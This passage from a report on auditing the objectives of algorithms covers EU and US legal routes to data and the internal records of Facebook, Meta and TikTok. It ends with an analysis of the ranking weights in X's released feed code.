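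Access to data is not enough if the data are poor. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health-care coverage. The auditor only had to compare results between groups, which is about as simple as audits get. Even so, common ways of trimming or anonymising individual records could sharply increase the error in the auditor's estimates. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation could hand over poor data, take credit for being transparent and keep the disparities hidden. An auditor should therefore specify the fields, sample size and level of detail when requesting data.

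More recent work on the most advanced AI models recommends giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information for cases like a minor update to white-box access with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, in practice, outsiders often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

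An auditor who can't rely on goodwill needs a legal right to see the system. Outsiders auditing security agencies mostly use freedom-of-information requests. The law gives stronger rights of access to feeds and credit systems, at least in the EU.

### Feeds and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places some duties on every online intermediary and the heaviest on very large platforms, which are those with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes the arrangement as a pyramid. Five articles matter most for an audit of a feed's objective:

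- Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They have to include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.
- Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections, children and mental health. They have to consider how their recommender systems contribute.
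- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for example by changing the recommender system.
- Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly independent audit and to give the auditors the data they need.
- Article 40 lets regulators demand data, as well as explanations of how a platform's algorithms work and how the company tests them. It also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks.

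Article 27 applies well beyond the largest platforms, but it doesn't require numbers, so a company can list likes and replies as important criteria without giving the weight of either. The list still gives an auditor a written claim to check. If a platform's terms rank likes above replies but its settings weight replies 27 times as heavily as likes, the auditor has found a gap between the stated purpose and the specified objective.

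Articles 34 and 37 create what *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) calls two auditing circles, one in which the company looks for risks and one in which an outside auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties. Neither article requires anyone to write down what the feed maximises. Meßmer and Degeling warned early on that, without concrete methods, this arrangement could lead to "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. The EU has since adopted more detailed rules for auditors, but these don't guarantee good audits.

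Article 40 of the DSA is the most promising route, especially for regulators, who can ask directly for the weights and the reasons behind them. A company that breaches the DSA risks a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and the European Commission has already taken action against TikTok and X.

Researchers have to connect their request to a systemic risk, so wanting to know what the feed is for won't be enough. Meßmer and Degeling suggest breaking a broad risk into a scenario that names the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect. In one of their examples, a young adult in a personal crisis sees too much content about self-harm in their timeline, which could add to a rise in mental health crises. A scenario about replies might be that people who follow politics see more hostile posts because the main feed favours replies, and that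 this worsens political conflict. A researcher could then justify asking for the reply weight and for the experiments the company ran before choosing it. The Commission's rules on researcher access, which took effect in October 2025, give the results of such experiments as an example of data that researchers can request.

Platforms can ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Zaccour and colleagues note that the DSA also expects platforms to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data unless this would make the research impossible. Given their findings on anonymised data, researchers would do well to show in advance how much accuracy their study would lose by using it.

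### Credit scores and EU data protection law

The DSA doesn't cover lenders, so someone auditing a credit score in the EU has to start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

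The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

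The court held that a company in this position must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result. For example, a company might say that an applicant would have passed with two more years at the same address. A company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complex.

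The word "actually" matters most to an auditor. The court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one behind the refusal, so one person's request can reveal that a company's official account doesn't match its live system. The ruling is less helpful on the objective itself, because an explanation of how a person's data affected a score need not include what the score predicts. A lawyer could argue that the "principles" of a score include its target variable, but the court didn't decide that point.

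Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrecy excused it from giving CK any more information. Austrian law supported the refusal, since it generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person gets to see. The same applies when the explanation would contain other people's personal data.

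This may give auditors access, because the authority or court may need an expert to interpret what it receives. In CK's case, the Viennese court had appointed an expert who wanted to see the formula, CK's value on each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. Somebody could use these to check whether the company's explanation was true. Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their own investigations, which could include the target variable. However, Zaccour and colleagues note that authorities may lack the resources for audits and usually investigate in other ways. The courts are also slow. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the case went back to Vienna for a decision on what she should receive.

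### When the AI Act will apply to credit scoring

The EU's AI Act will address objectives more directly. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to keep technical documentation that includes what the system is designed to optimise for. This comes close to a legal duty to write down the specified objective. Regulators can demand this documentation, but the public can't.

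The duty does not apply yet. The EU has postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The new date also applies to high-risk systems in migration. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

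Even in December 2027, the duties won't apply to every system. Systems already on the market have a grace period, and the duties apply to a private lender's older system only if its design changes significantly. A lender that makes only minor changes to its old scoring model could stay outside the rules for years.

### US credit after the change to Regulation B

The United States has made it harder to challenge a lender's objective. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and is implemented through a set of rules called Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B recognised "disparate impact", which meant a lender could unintentionally break the law with a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately hurt one group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful one couldn't meet as well.

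The part about less harmful alternatives was especially useful for auditing objectives, because it made the choice of target variable a legal question. If a lender ranked applicants by expected profit and this excluded many more Black applicants than white ones, a court could ask whether ranking by default risk would have served the business just as well.

On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the new wording. Neutral criteria now violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if a lender designed or applied them as stand-ins for a characteristic like race, with the intention of favouring or harming people on that basis. The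 CFPB maintains that this is the best reading of the statute. Orrick's summary, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule.

The change weakens the grounds for an audit in two ways. A statistical gap between groups used to be enough to start a case under the Act, and outsiders could sometimes find one without the lender's help. Now they need evidence of intent, which is mostly in internal messages and design documents that they would have to sue to obtain. Lenders also have less reason to examine their own targets, because the new rule no longer requires them to show that they looked for a fairer option. A memo comparing two targets was always a legal risk, but it could help a lender show this.

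Some of the organisations suing the CFPB look for such problems as part of their work. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) lists two private companies among the plaintiffs, including BLDS, which does statistical analysis for lenders and public agencies. Another plaintiff, the National Fair Housing Alliance, alleges that its work on disparate impact will stop because lenders will no longer engage with it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The prediction is plausible, since few companies pay to look for a problem that is no longer illegal, though these plaintiffs have an interest in making it.

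Several legal routes remain:

- Lenders still have to send adverse-action notices, which give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. These reveal something about a system's inputs but not what it predicts.
- Lenders still have to keep records of applications, for 25 months in the case of consumer credit. An auditor who waits longer may find that the evidence has gone.
- The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home loans. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015, so the claims would survive even if the federal housing department repealed its own rule on the subject, as it proposed in January 2026.
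- Some states allow disparate-impact claims over other kinds of credit. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that its state law may still apply to them.

An auditor of a mortgage model therefore has a stronger legal basis for a claim than an auditor of a credit card or car loan model, who may have to limit the claim to customers in particular states. State rules are being challenged as well. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

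The federal change will probably last at least well into 2027. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the loser is likely to appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Civil rights and community development groups filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October, which the NCLC announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

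An auditor can also compare a lender's system with what the lender says about it, which requires no finding of discrimination. US law still bans deceptive claims to consumers. If a lender tells applicants that it considers only their ability to repay, but its system favours people who are likely to pay late fees, the claim could be unlawful whatever happens to Regulation B.

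## Reconstructing the objective from internal records

An auditor who can read an organisation's documents and question its staff can rebuild a system's objective by retracing the decisions behind it:

1. Find the business goal. Planning documents and bonus schemes record the numbers that managers had to raise, which may have little to do with the purpose the organisation announced.
2. Trace the target variable back to that goal, noting each target that the team dropped and why. At CarCorp, the trail would have led from "credit score above 500" back to keeping car dealers as customers.
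3. List the experiments behind each launch, the metric that decided it and any metric that the team refused to let fall.
4. Date every change of weight. Record who proposed it, who approved it and when it reached users.
5. Interview everyone who could veto a launch, including legal, policy and communications staff, whose names may not appear in any engineering document.

Rejected launches are often the most informative. If a company says it cares about both its users' well-being and their time on the app, approving changes that improve both doesn't reveal which it puts first. If it rejects a change that would improve well-being on the grounds that time on the app would fall, that is some evidence that it puts time first. A single rejection may have other causes, so the auditor should look for several such rejections and ask who made each decision. The launches that Instagram approved despite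 a fall in time spent are useful for the same reason.

### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a method for employees who audit their own company's systems before launch. The last column of this table adapts the method to a shifted objective.

| Stage | What the auditors do | How a shifted objective could show up |
|---|---|---|
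| Scoping | Review the system's motivation and intended impact, and confirm the principles it should meet | The project proposal gives a different goal from the public announcement |
| Mapping | Identify who worked on the system, review its earlier versions and interview staff | Staff disagree about the goal, or an earlier version had another target |
| Artefact collection | Check that the team has produced every document it should have | Nobody can find a reason for a change of target or weight |
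| Testing | Try inputs chosen to make the system fail | The system favours something that no document mentions |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the expectations from scoping, and plan fixes | The auditors find a gap between the purpose and the behaviour |

Auditors probably have their best chance of catching a shift during mapping. Raji and colleagues advise interviewers to listen for what the metrics leave out and for the values implicit in them. Interviewing several teams can also reveal how their decisions interact, which any one team's files probably won't show.

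Documents are often scattered or missing, in which case auditors can write them afterwards or make the team do it. This is better than nothing, but an explanation written three years after a team chose a weight is weak evidence of why they chose it, because its authors know how things turned out.

The method also borrows from medical device regulation. US law requires device makers to keep a "design history file", which documents each stage of a product's development. Raji and colleagues propose an equivalent for algorithms that would let a later reader reconstruct the key decisions. The file would be very useful for auditing objectives, but only if the team kept updating it after launch, since an audit that ends at launch can't catch a weight that someone changes two years later.

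Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests. They also illustrate the method with two invented clients, one wanting a smile detector for photo booths and the other a tool for screening child-abuse reports, so the paper doesn't show how well the method works in a real company.

### Decision provenance

A design history file depends on people writing things down. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes that systems record much of their own history. Decision provenance is a record of the data that led to a decision, how the system processed that data, who was responsible at each point and what the decision later affected.

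Developers can write each program to log specific information, which keeps the records short but misses anything they didn't think to include. Alternatively, the underlying platform can log every flow of data between programs, which misses less but produces enormous and complicated records.

A good log could show that a feed raised the weight of replies in its post scores from 10 to 20 on 3 March, even if nobody wrote a memo about it. It could also reveal a change made by another company. Suppose a bank's data supplier starts counting borrowers as defaulters after 60 days instead of 90. The bank's own code and documents would stay the same, but a record of how the supplier processed the data could reveal the new definition.

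The log wouldn't show why anyone made the change. Singh and colleagues accept that software can't observe what employees intend, so somebody has to record it by hand. They also point out that the records may have serious consequences for the organisations keeping them, which gives those organisations a reason to leave things out. An auditor can use provenance to establish what changed and when, then ask staff about the reasons.

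### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive consumption, especially of video. He said the change was meant to improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Much of what the public knows about the decision comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021.

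*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive that the company publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives were compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

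Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. The weight of a comment therefore partly reflected how well comments got people to post again, which was one of Facebook's business problems. These were the points for the first half of 2018:

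| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30 points, so the reporters may have seen different versions of the scale.)

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different words or symbols. A five-word insult from a stranger was therefore worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, or nine times the basic value of a like. Jenna Burrell, the sociologist who distinguished the three sources of opacity, told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, since the document didn't mention asking users about what people actually wrote.

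In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about the effects. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care did poorly. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant, they were worth 480,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes.

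Facebook's own researchers found similar problems:

- In the summer of 2018, many users told them that their feeds had got worse.
- In November 2018, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.
- In April 2019, two researchers reported that European political parties felt pushed towards negative campaigning. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change.

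The party's figure is its own estimate, and parties and publishers both had an interest in blaming Facebook for their difficulties. Facebook's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that the scale rewarded arguments. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the feed already took account of likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested MSI three times before launch.

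The documents are also better evidence of the company's priorities than the announcement. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more video, although Zuckerberg had presented the change partly as a move away from passively watching video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". Calling MSI a tactic suggests that the team's goal was to grow sessions, whatever the feed's formula contained.

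It's less clear whether time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, but according to the internal note that Metz read, time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook. An auditor would need to know what each metric counted before deciding whether the prediction was right.

The clearest evidence about vetoes concerns "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to share it or comment. In tests, reducing its role for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. After meeting Zuckerberg, Stepanov told colleagues that he was open to testing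 this, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That sentence identifies who could stop a launch and which metric would decide it. But it is Stepanov's summary, so an auditor would also want Zuckerberg's own account.

### How the angry reaction lost its weight

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) used the same disclosures to date each change in the weight of the angry emoji.

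| Date | Weight (a like counts as 1) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Facebook gives all the emoji reactions the same weight |
| 2018 | 4 | Facebook cuts all of them equally |
| 2019 | 4 | Staff propose lower weights for "angry", without success |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Facebook cuts all the reactions again |
| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook stops counting "angry" and raises "love" and "sad" to 2 |

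In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. Internally, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and signalled a stronger response. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. For example, it weighted live video at up to 600, and capped this at 60 only after the Capitol riot in January 2021. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike, although this would lead Facebook to show similar posts more often.

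People clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week, according to a 2020 document, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added up to only about 3 per cent of the points from likes. But Facebook's researchers had found by 2019 that the emoji was linked to misinformation, so its weight could matter a lot for the posts that worried them most.

To lower the weight for anger alone, executives had to accept different weights for different emotions. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". The case for a change grew stronger when further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts.

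By July 2020, staff were choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5. Metz reports that they asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable" and settled on 0. An auditor who interviewed only engineers could easily have missed the communications department's role.

After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. By then, the weight on the angry emoji seems to have brought Facebook no benefit. Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time, so the change to the angry emoji's weight may not account for all of the improvement.

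An internal document can also mislead an auditor. In late 2019, Facebook staff proposed that "love" and "sad" should be worth four likes, and the riskier emojis less. Facebook rejected the proposal and did not weight the emojis differently until September 2020. An auditor who found only the proposal might conclude that the change happened in 2019.

A rule may not work even when a company does build it. Facebook tried to push harmful posts down the feed by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but Merrill and Oremus report that some scored as much as a billion, so they could still reach the top with half their scores.

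Haugen's documents are a selection, and readers outside the company have seen only part of it. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) published 37 of the files but left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. The document titles are still a good guide to what an auditor should request, such as notes on each change to a metric, launch announcements and a survey of users whom Facebook had kept out of a ranking change for comparison. An auditor inside the company could ask for the missing parts and any replies from colleagues who disagreed.

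### Engagement goals in US court records

Lawsuits over harm to young users have brought out more records. By February 2026, more than 1,500 cases were waiting on the result of a test case in Los Angeles, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). The plaintiff, a young woman, argued that Instagram and YouTube had deliberately designed their products to be addictive.

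Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising time spent by 12 per cent in 2016. Zuckerberg answered that the company no longer had such goals, and argued that people use Instagram more because it is valuable. Lanier also showed documents about increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old, and that he said Meta should build useful services that connect people with family and friends.

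A more recent document, from 2022, listed "milestones" for Instagram in which average daily use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The television station KQ2 reported that Zuckerberg denied these were goals and described them as the growth Meta would expect from doing its job well. Companies do forecast many things they don't try to maximise. An auditor could test whether the milestones were goals by checking whether any team's bonus depended on reaching 46 minutes, and whether Meta changed its plans when use fell short.

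The 2015 email is good evidence of what the company wanted that year, but it doesn't prove that Instagram's ranking formula contained a term for time. As with sessions, Meta could have pursued the goal by choosing which changes to launch.

OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes internal documents about a safety tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. In them, TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". In a test, the tool cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and another employee said the aim was to contribute to the number of daily users.

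Kentucky, one of more than a dozen states that sued TikTok in October 2024, alleged that the company planned to "revisit the design" of its time-limit tool if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10 per cent, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. If Kentucky is right, TikTok would accept only a limited drop in use. That is strong evidence of how the company decided on the tool's launch, but weak evidence of what the video feed maximises.

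TikTok's spokesperson, Alex Haurek, said that the complaint relied on misleading quotes and outdated documents taken out of context. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. The passages became public only because Kentucky had redacted them so badly that reporters could read them by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the whole complaint at the request of the state's attorney general, as Louisville Public Media (2024) reported. Kentucky's lawyers had picked the quotes to support their case, so an auditor would want the full experiment report, including any measures of success that the lawyers had no reason to quote.

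A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, a day after Meta lost a case in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict. In August, according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026), a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, where jurors heard about internal documents that called young users "the best ones" and teenagers "hooked".

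Meta settled in the trial's second week, agreeing to pay 47 states $17 billion. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying in defence of Meta's record on child safety, but Zuckerberg had not yet testified. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists new safeguards for children, including a hard cap on daily use and a ban on notifications during school hours. A cap limits how long a child can scroll but does not change the ranking weights.

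The second Los Angeles case ended in settlements too. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, after Alphabet, Meta and TikTok, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026). These settlements spared the companies further testimony about their goals, and any documents the lawyers had planned to show the jury may now stay private.

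## Reading the code, settings and models

An auditor has to read a system's code and settings to find out what a company built, because documents and interviews show only what people there meant to build. X is the best case to learn from, because it released code for its For You feed in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and many outsiders have tried to work out the feed's objective from it. They have had mixed success, mostly because X published its ranking weights in 2023 and then no new ones until August 2026.

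### The weights Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023, but the weights weren't in it. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that engineers adjust the weights often and so keep them apart from the code, which meant that Twitter had to publish them separately. The file covers ten predicted actions and gives these weights for 5 April 2023:

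| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying to a post | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Asking to see less, muting or blocking | −74 |
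| Reporting the post | −369 |

Secondary accounts of these numbers differ. In the file, a reply counts as much as 27 likes or 13.5 reposts. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, values a reply at 27 reposts. That may be a slip or come from the first version of the file, since Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter replaced its original weights. A blog post called *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* gives a different scale, with 30 for a like, 20 for a repost and 1 for a reply. Those weights would mostly reward approval, whereas the ones in the published file mostly reward conversation. The blog's numbers seem to come from a simpler scoring step that helps find candidate posts for the main ranker. An auditor who quotes a weight should therefore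 give its date and the ranker it belongs to.

The weights apply to the predicted chance of each action, so they don't show how much one real action is worth relative to another. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* misreads them this way when it equates one reply that the author engages with to 150 likes. Rare actions need large weights to make a difference. According to the file, Twitter first set the weights so that each action would contribute about the same amount on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. The file doesn't name those metrics, so it doesn't explain what the weights were meant to achieve.

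Even so, Narayanan considered the formula the most important thing Twitter had revealed, and the first of its kind from a major platform. The heavy penalty for negative feedback encouraged Narayanan, because it meant people could improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. Narayanan also thought the formula seemed to ignore passive signals, such as pausing over a post, which tend to promote material people can't help staring at. This was slightly too generous, since the file gives 10 points for staying in a conversation for two minutes.

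Outsiders couldn't calculate a real post's score from the weights without the trained models, which Twitter couldn't release without exposing user data. Twitter also withheld the code used to train its detection models for most kinds of rule-breaking content, because it was concerned that people would use the code to evade detection.

The release showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. These multipliers don't show how many more people saw the posts. A higher score might move a post from fortieth place to thirty-ninth or from tenth to first, depending on the scores of competing posts, and each change in position also affects how many people respond. Narayanan points out that only Twitter could know the effect on reach, and only if it had run an experiment.

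### A backwards walk through the 2025 code

When Elon Musk, X's owner, announced the first release, he promised that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer tested how far that was true of the September 2025 update. They had few examples to follow, as a review they cite found only one algorithm audit out of 176, on news apps, in which researchers had read source code directly.

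X's repository has about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Reading it from beginning to end would be impractical, and the reader would still miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore start from the finished feed and work back towards its sources, in five steps:

1. List what to inspect. The company's public statements show which parts it describes as live or new. Bekavac and Mayer use these statements only to decide where to look.
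2. Enter the code at the point where it assembles the feed that users see.
3. Check reachability, which means setting aside any code that the feed's current pipeline never calls.
4. Trace the inputs of each remaining part until they either resolve inside the release or lead out of it.
5. Classify each part by how much an outsider can inspect, and record each missing piece as a dead-end.

The 2025 update made the first step easier. X added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195 in a single change, so comparing the two versions showed what was new. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references across files, then checked every claim themselves against a fixed copy of the code.

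Their classification has four tiers:

| Tier | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values it runs with | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to a service or model outside the release | The step that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
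| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table that lists "evergreen" posts |

The distinction between Tier I and Tier II matters most for an audit of objectives. An auditor who finds a Tier I rule has found part of the specified objective, but a Tier II rule shows only that X could pursue a particular goal, not whether it does or how strongly.

### Following one reply

Bekavac and Mayer show how the tiers work using a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark, scored for a viewer who doesn't follow that user.

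1. X gathers the reply from one of about 35 sources of posts by people the viewer doesn't follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each one supplies (Tier II), and several sources search indexes that X hasn't released (Tier III).
2. Filters check that the reply is less than 48 hours old, isn't a duplicate and is new to the viewer. These rules are in the code (Tier I).
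3. Outside services attach the author's paid status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if the feature is on, Grok's labels (Tier III).
4. An outside model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement (Tier III), and the code combines them using weights that it doesn't contain (Tier II). The code then multiplies the result by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply.
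5. If X has switched them on, four more filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent.
6. X mixes the surviving posts with advertisements, account recommendations and about twenty other modules. The code fixes their positions (Tier I), although one video carousel comes from a product that isn't in the release (Tier IV).

The two discounts leave the reply with 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its initial score. If that score was 0.80, the reply now scores 0.45, and an original post from a followed account could rank above it with 0.46. The discounts are part of the specified objective, since they favour original posts from accounts the viewer follows, whatever the 15 predictions are. But 0.75 is only the default in the code, and X can override it while the system runs.

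The scoring depends on a model and a set of numbers that X did not release, so outsiders can fully verify little beyond routine rules, such as the age limit and the position of advertisements.

### Predicted actions and rewarded actions

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in the code that the 2025 feed actually uses. Some are missing models, such as Navi and a second ranker called Phoenix. Others concern Grok, whose prompts and label definitions aren't in the release. The rest are mostly lists and settings that X maintains elsewhere. For example, X gives posts it considers "evergreen" extra routes into the pool of candidates, but nothing in the release shows who chooses them or by what criteria. (Those routes are off by default.)

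The main obstacle to auditing the objective is that all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0. With these defaults, every post in the live feed would score zero and there would be no ranking, so X must supply other values when the system runs.

The code limits those values. The weight for reporting a post can't be positive, and the five weights for time spent on a post can't be negative. But 22 of the 30 weights can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so for most actions the 2025 code doesn't show whether the action counts for or against a post. An auditor can see that the system predicts replies, but not whether X rewards them, penalises them or gives them no weight. X also built an option to add random noise to the weights, with the noise varying by user and by day, but this is off by default too.

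In the code that X released in August 2026, the ranker predicts whether a viewer will linger on a post but gives that prediction a weight of 0.0. A separate prediction of how many seconds the viewer will spend has a weight of 0.004 per second. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that release, calculates that 125 predicted seconds add as much to a score as a like predicted with certainty. An auditor who had only the list of predictions could easily have misjudged both weights.

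Code that no longer runs can also mislead auditors. When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left older pipelines in the repository. These contain 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define, including 17 weights from the 2023 ranker and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. All 36 look like dead ends until an auditor notices that the current feed never reaches them. An auditor who didn't check this might have announced that X was hiding its competitors' links, based on code that the new pipeline doesn't use.

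The treatment of paid accounts changed less visibly. In 2025 the multipliers from the first release were gone or left in old code, but the author's paid status was still an input to the ranking model. The model might have learned to favour paying users, rank them lower or ignore their status, and nobody could tell which from the code. X could therefore have dropped an explicit preference without losing its effect.

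Bekavac and Mayer suggest several things X could publish to close the gaps:

- the values of the weights and switches in use, for each group of users in an experiment
- the prompts behind Grok's labels, with error rates for each label
- a list of the pipelines that actually run
- updates that keep pace with the live system, so that auditors can date their findings

For most questions about the objective, the first item is more useful than all the others combined. Some questions also require a test. To find out whether paid status affects ranking, Bekavac and Mayer propose asking for the model's scores on matched posts with the author's paid status switched on and off. A researcher could send X requests this specific under Article 40 of the DSA.

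Their reachability check has a limit of its own. It follows the pipelines that the released code registers, and X may run different ones.

### The 2026 releases

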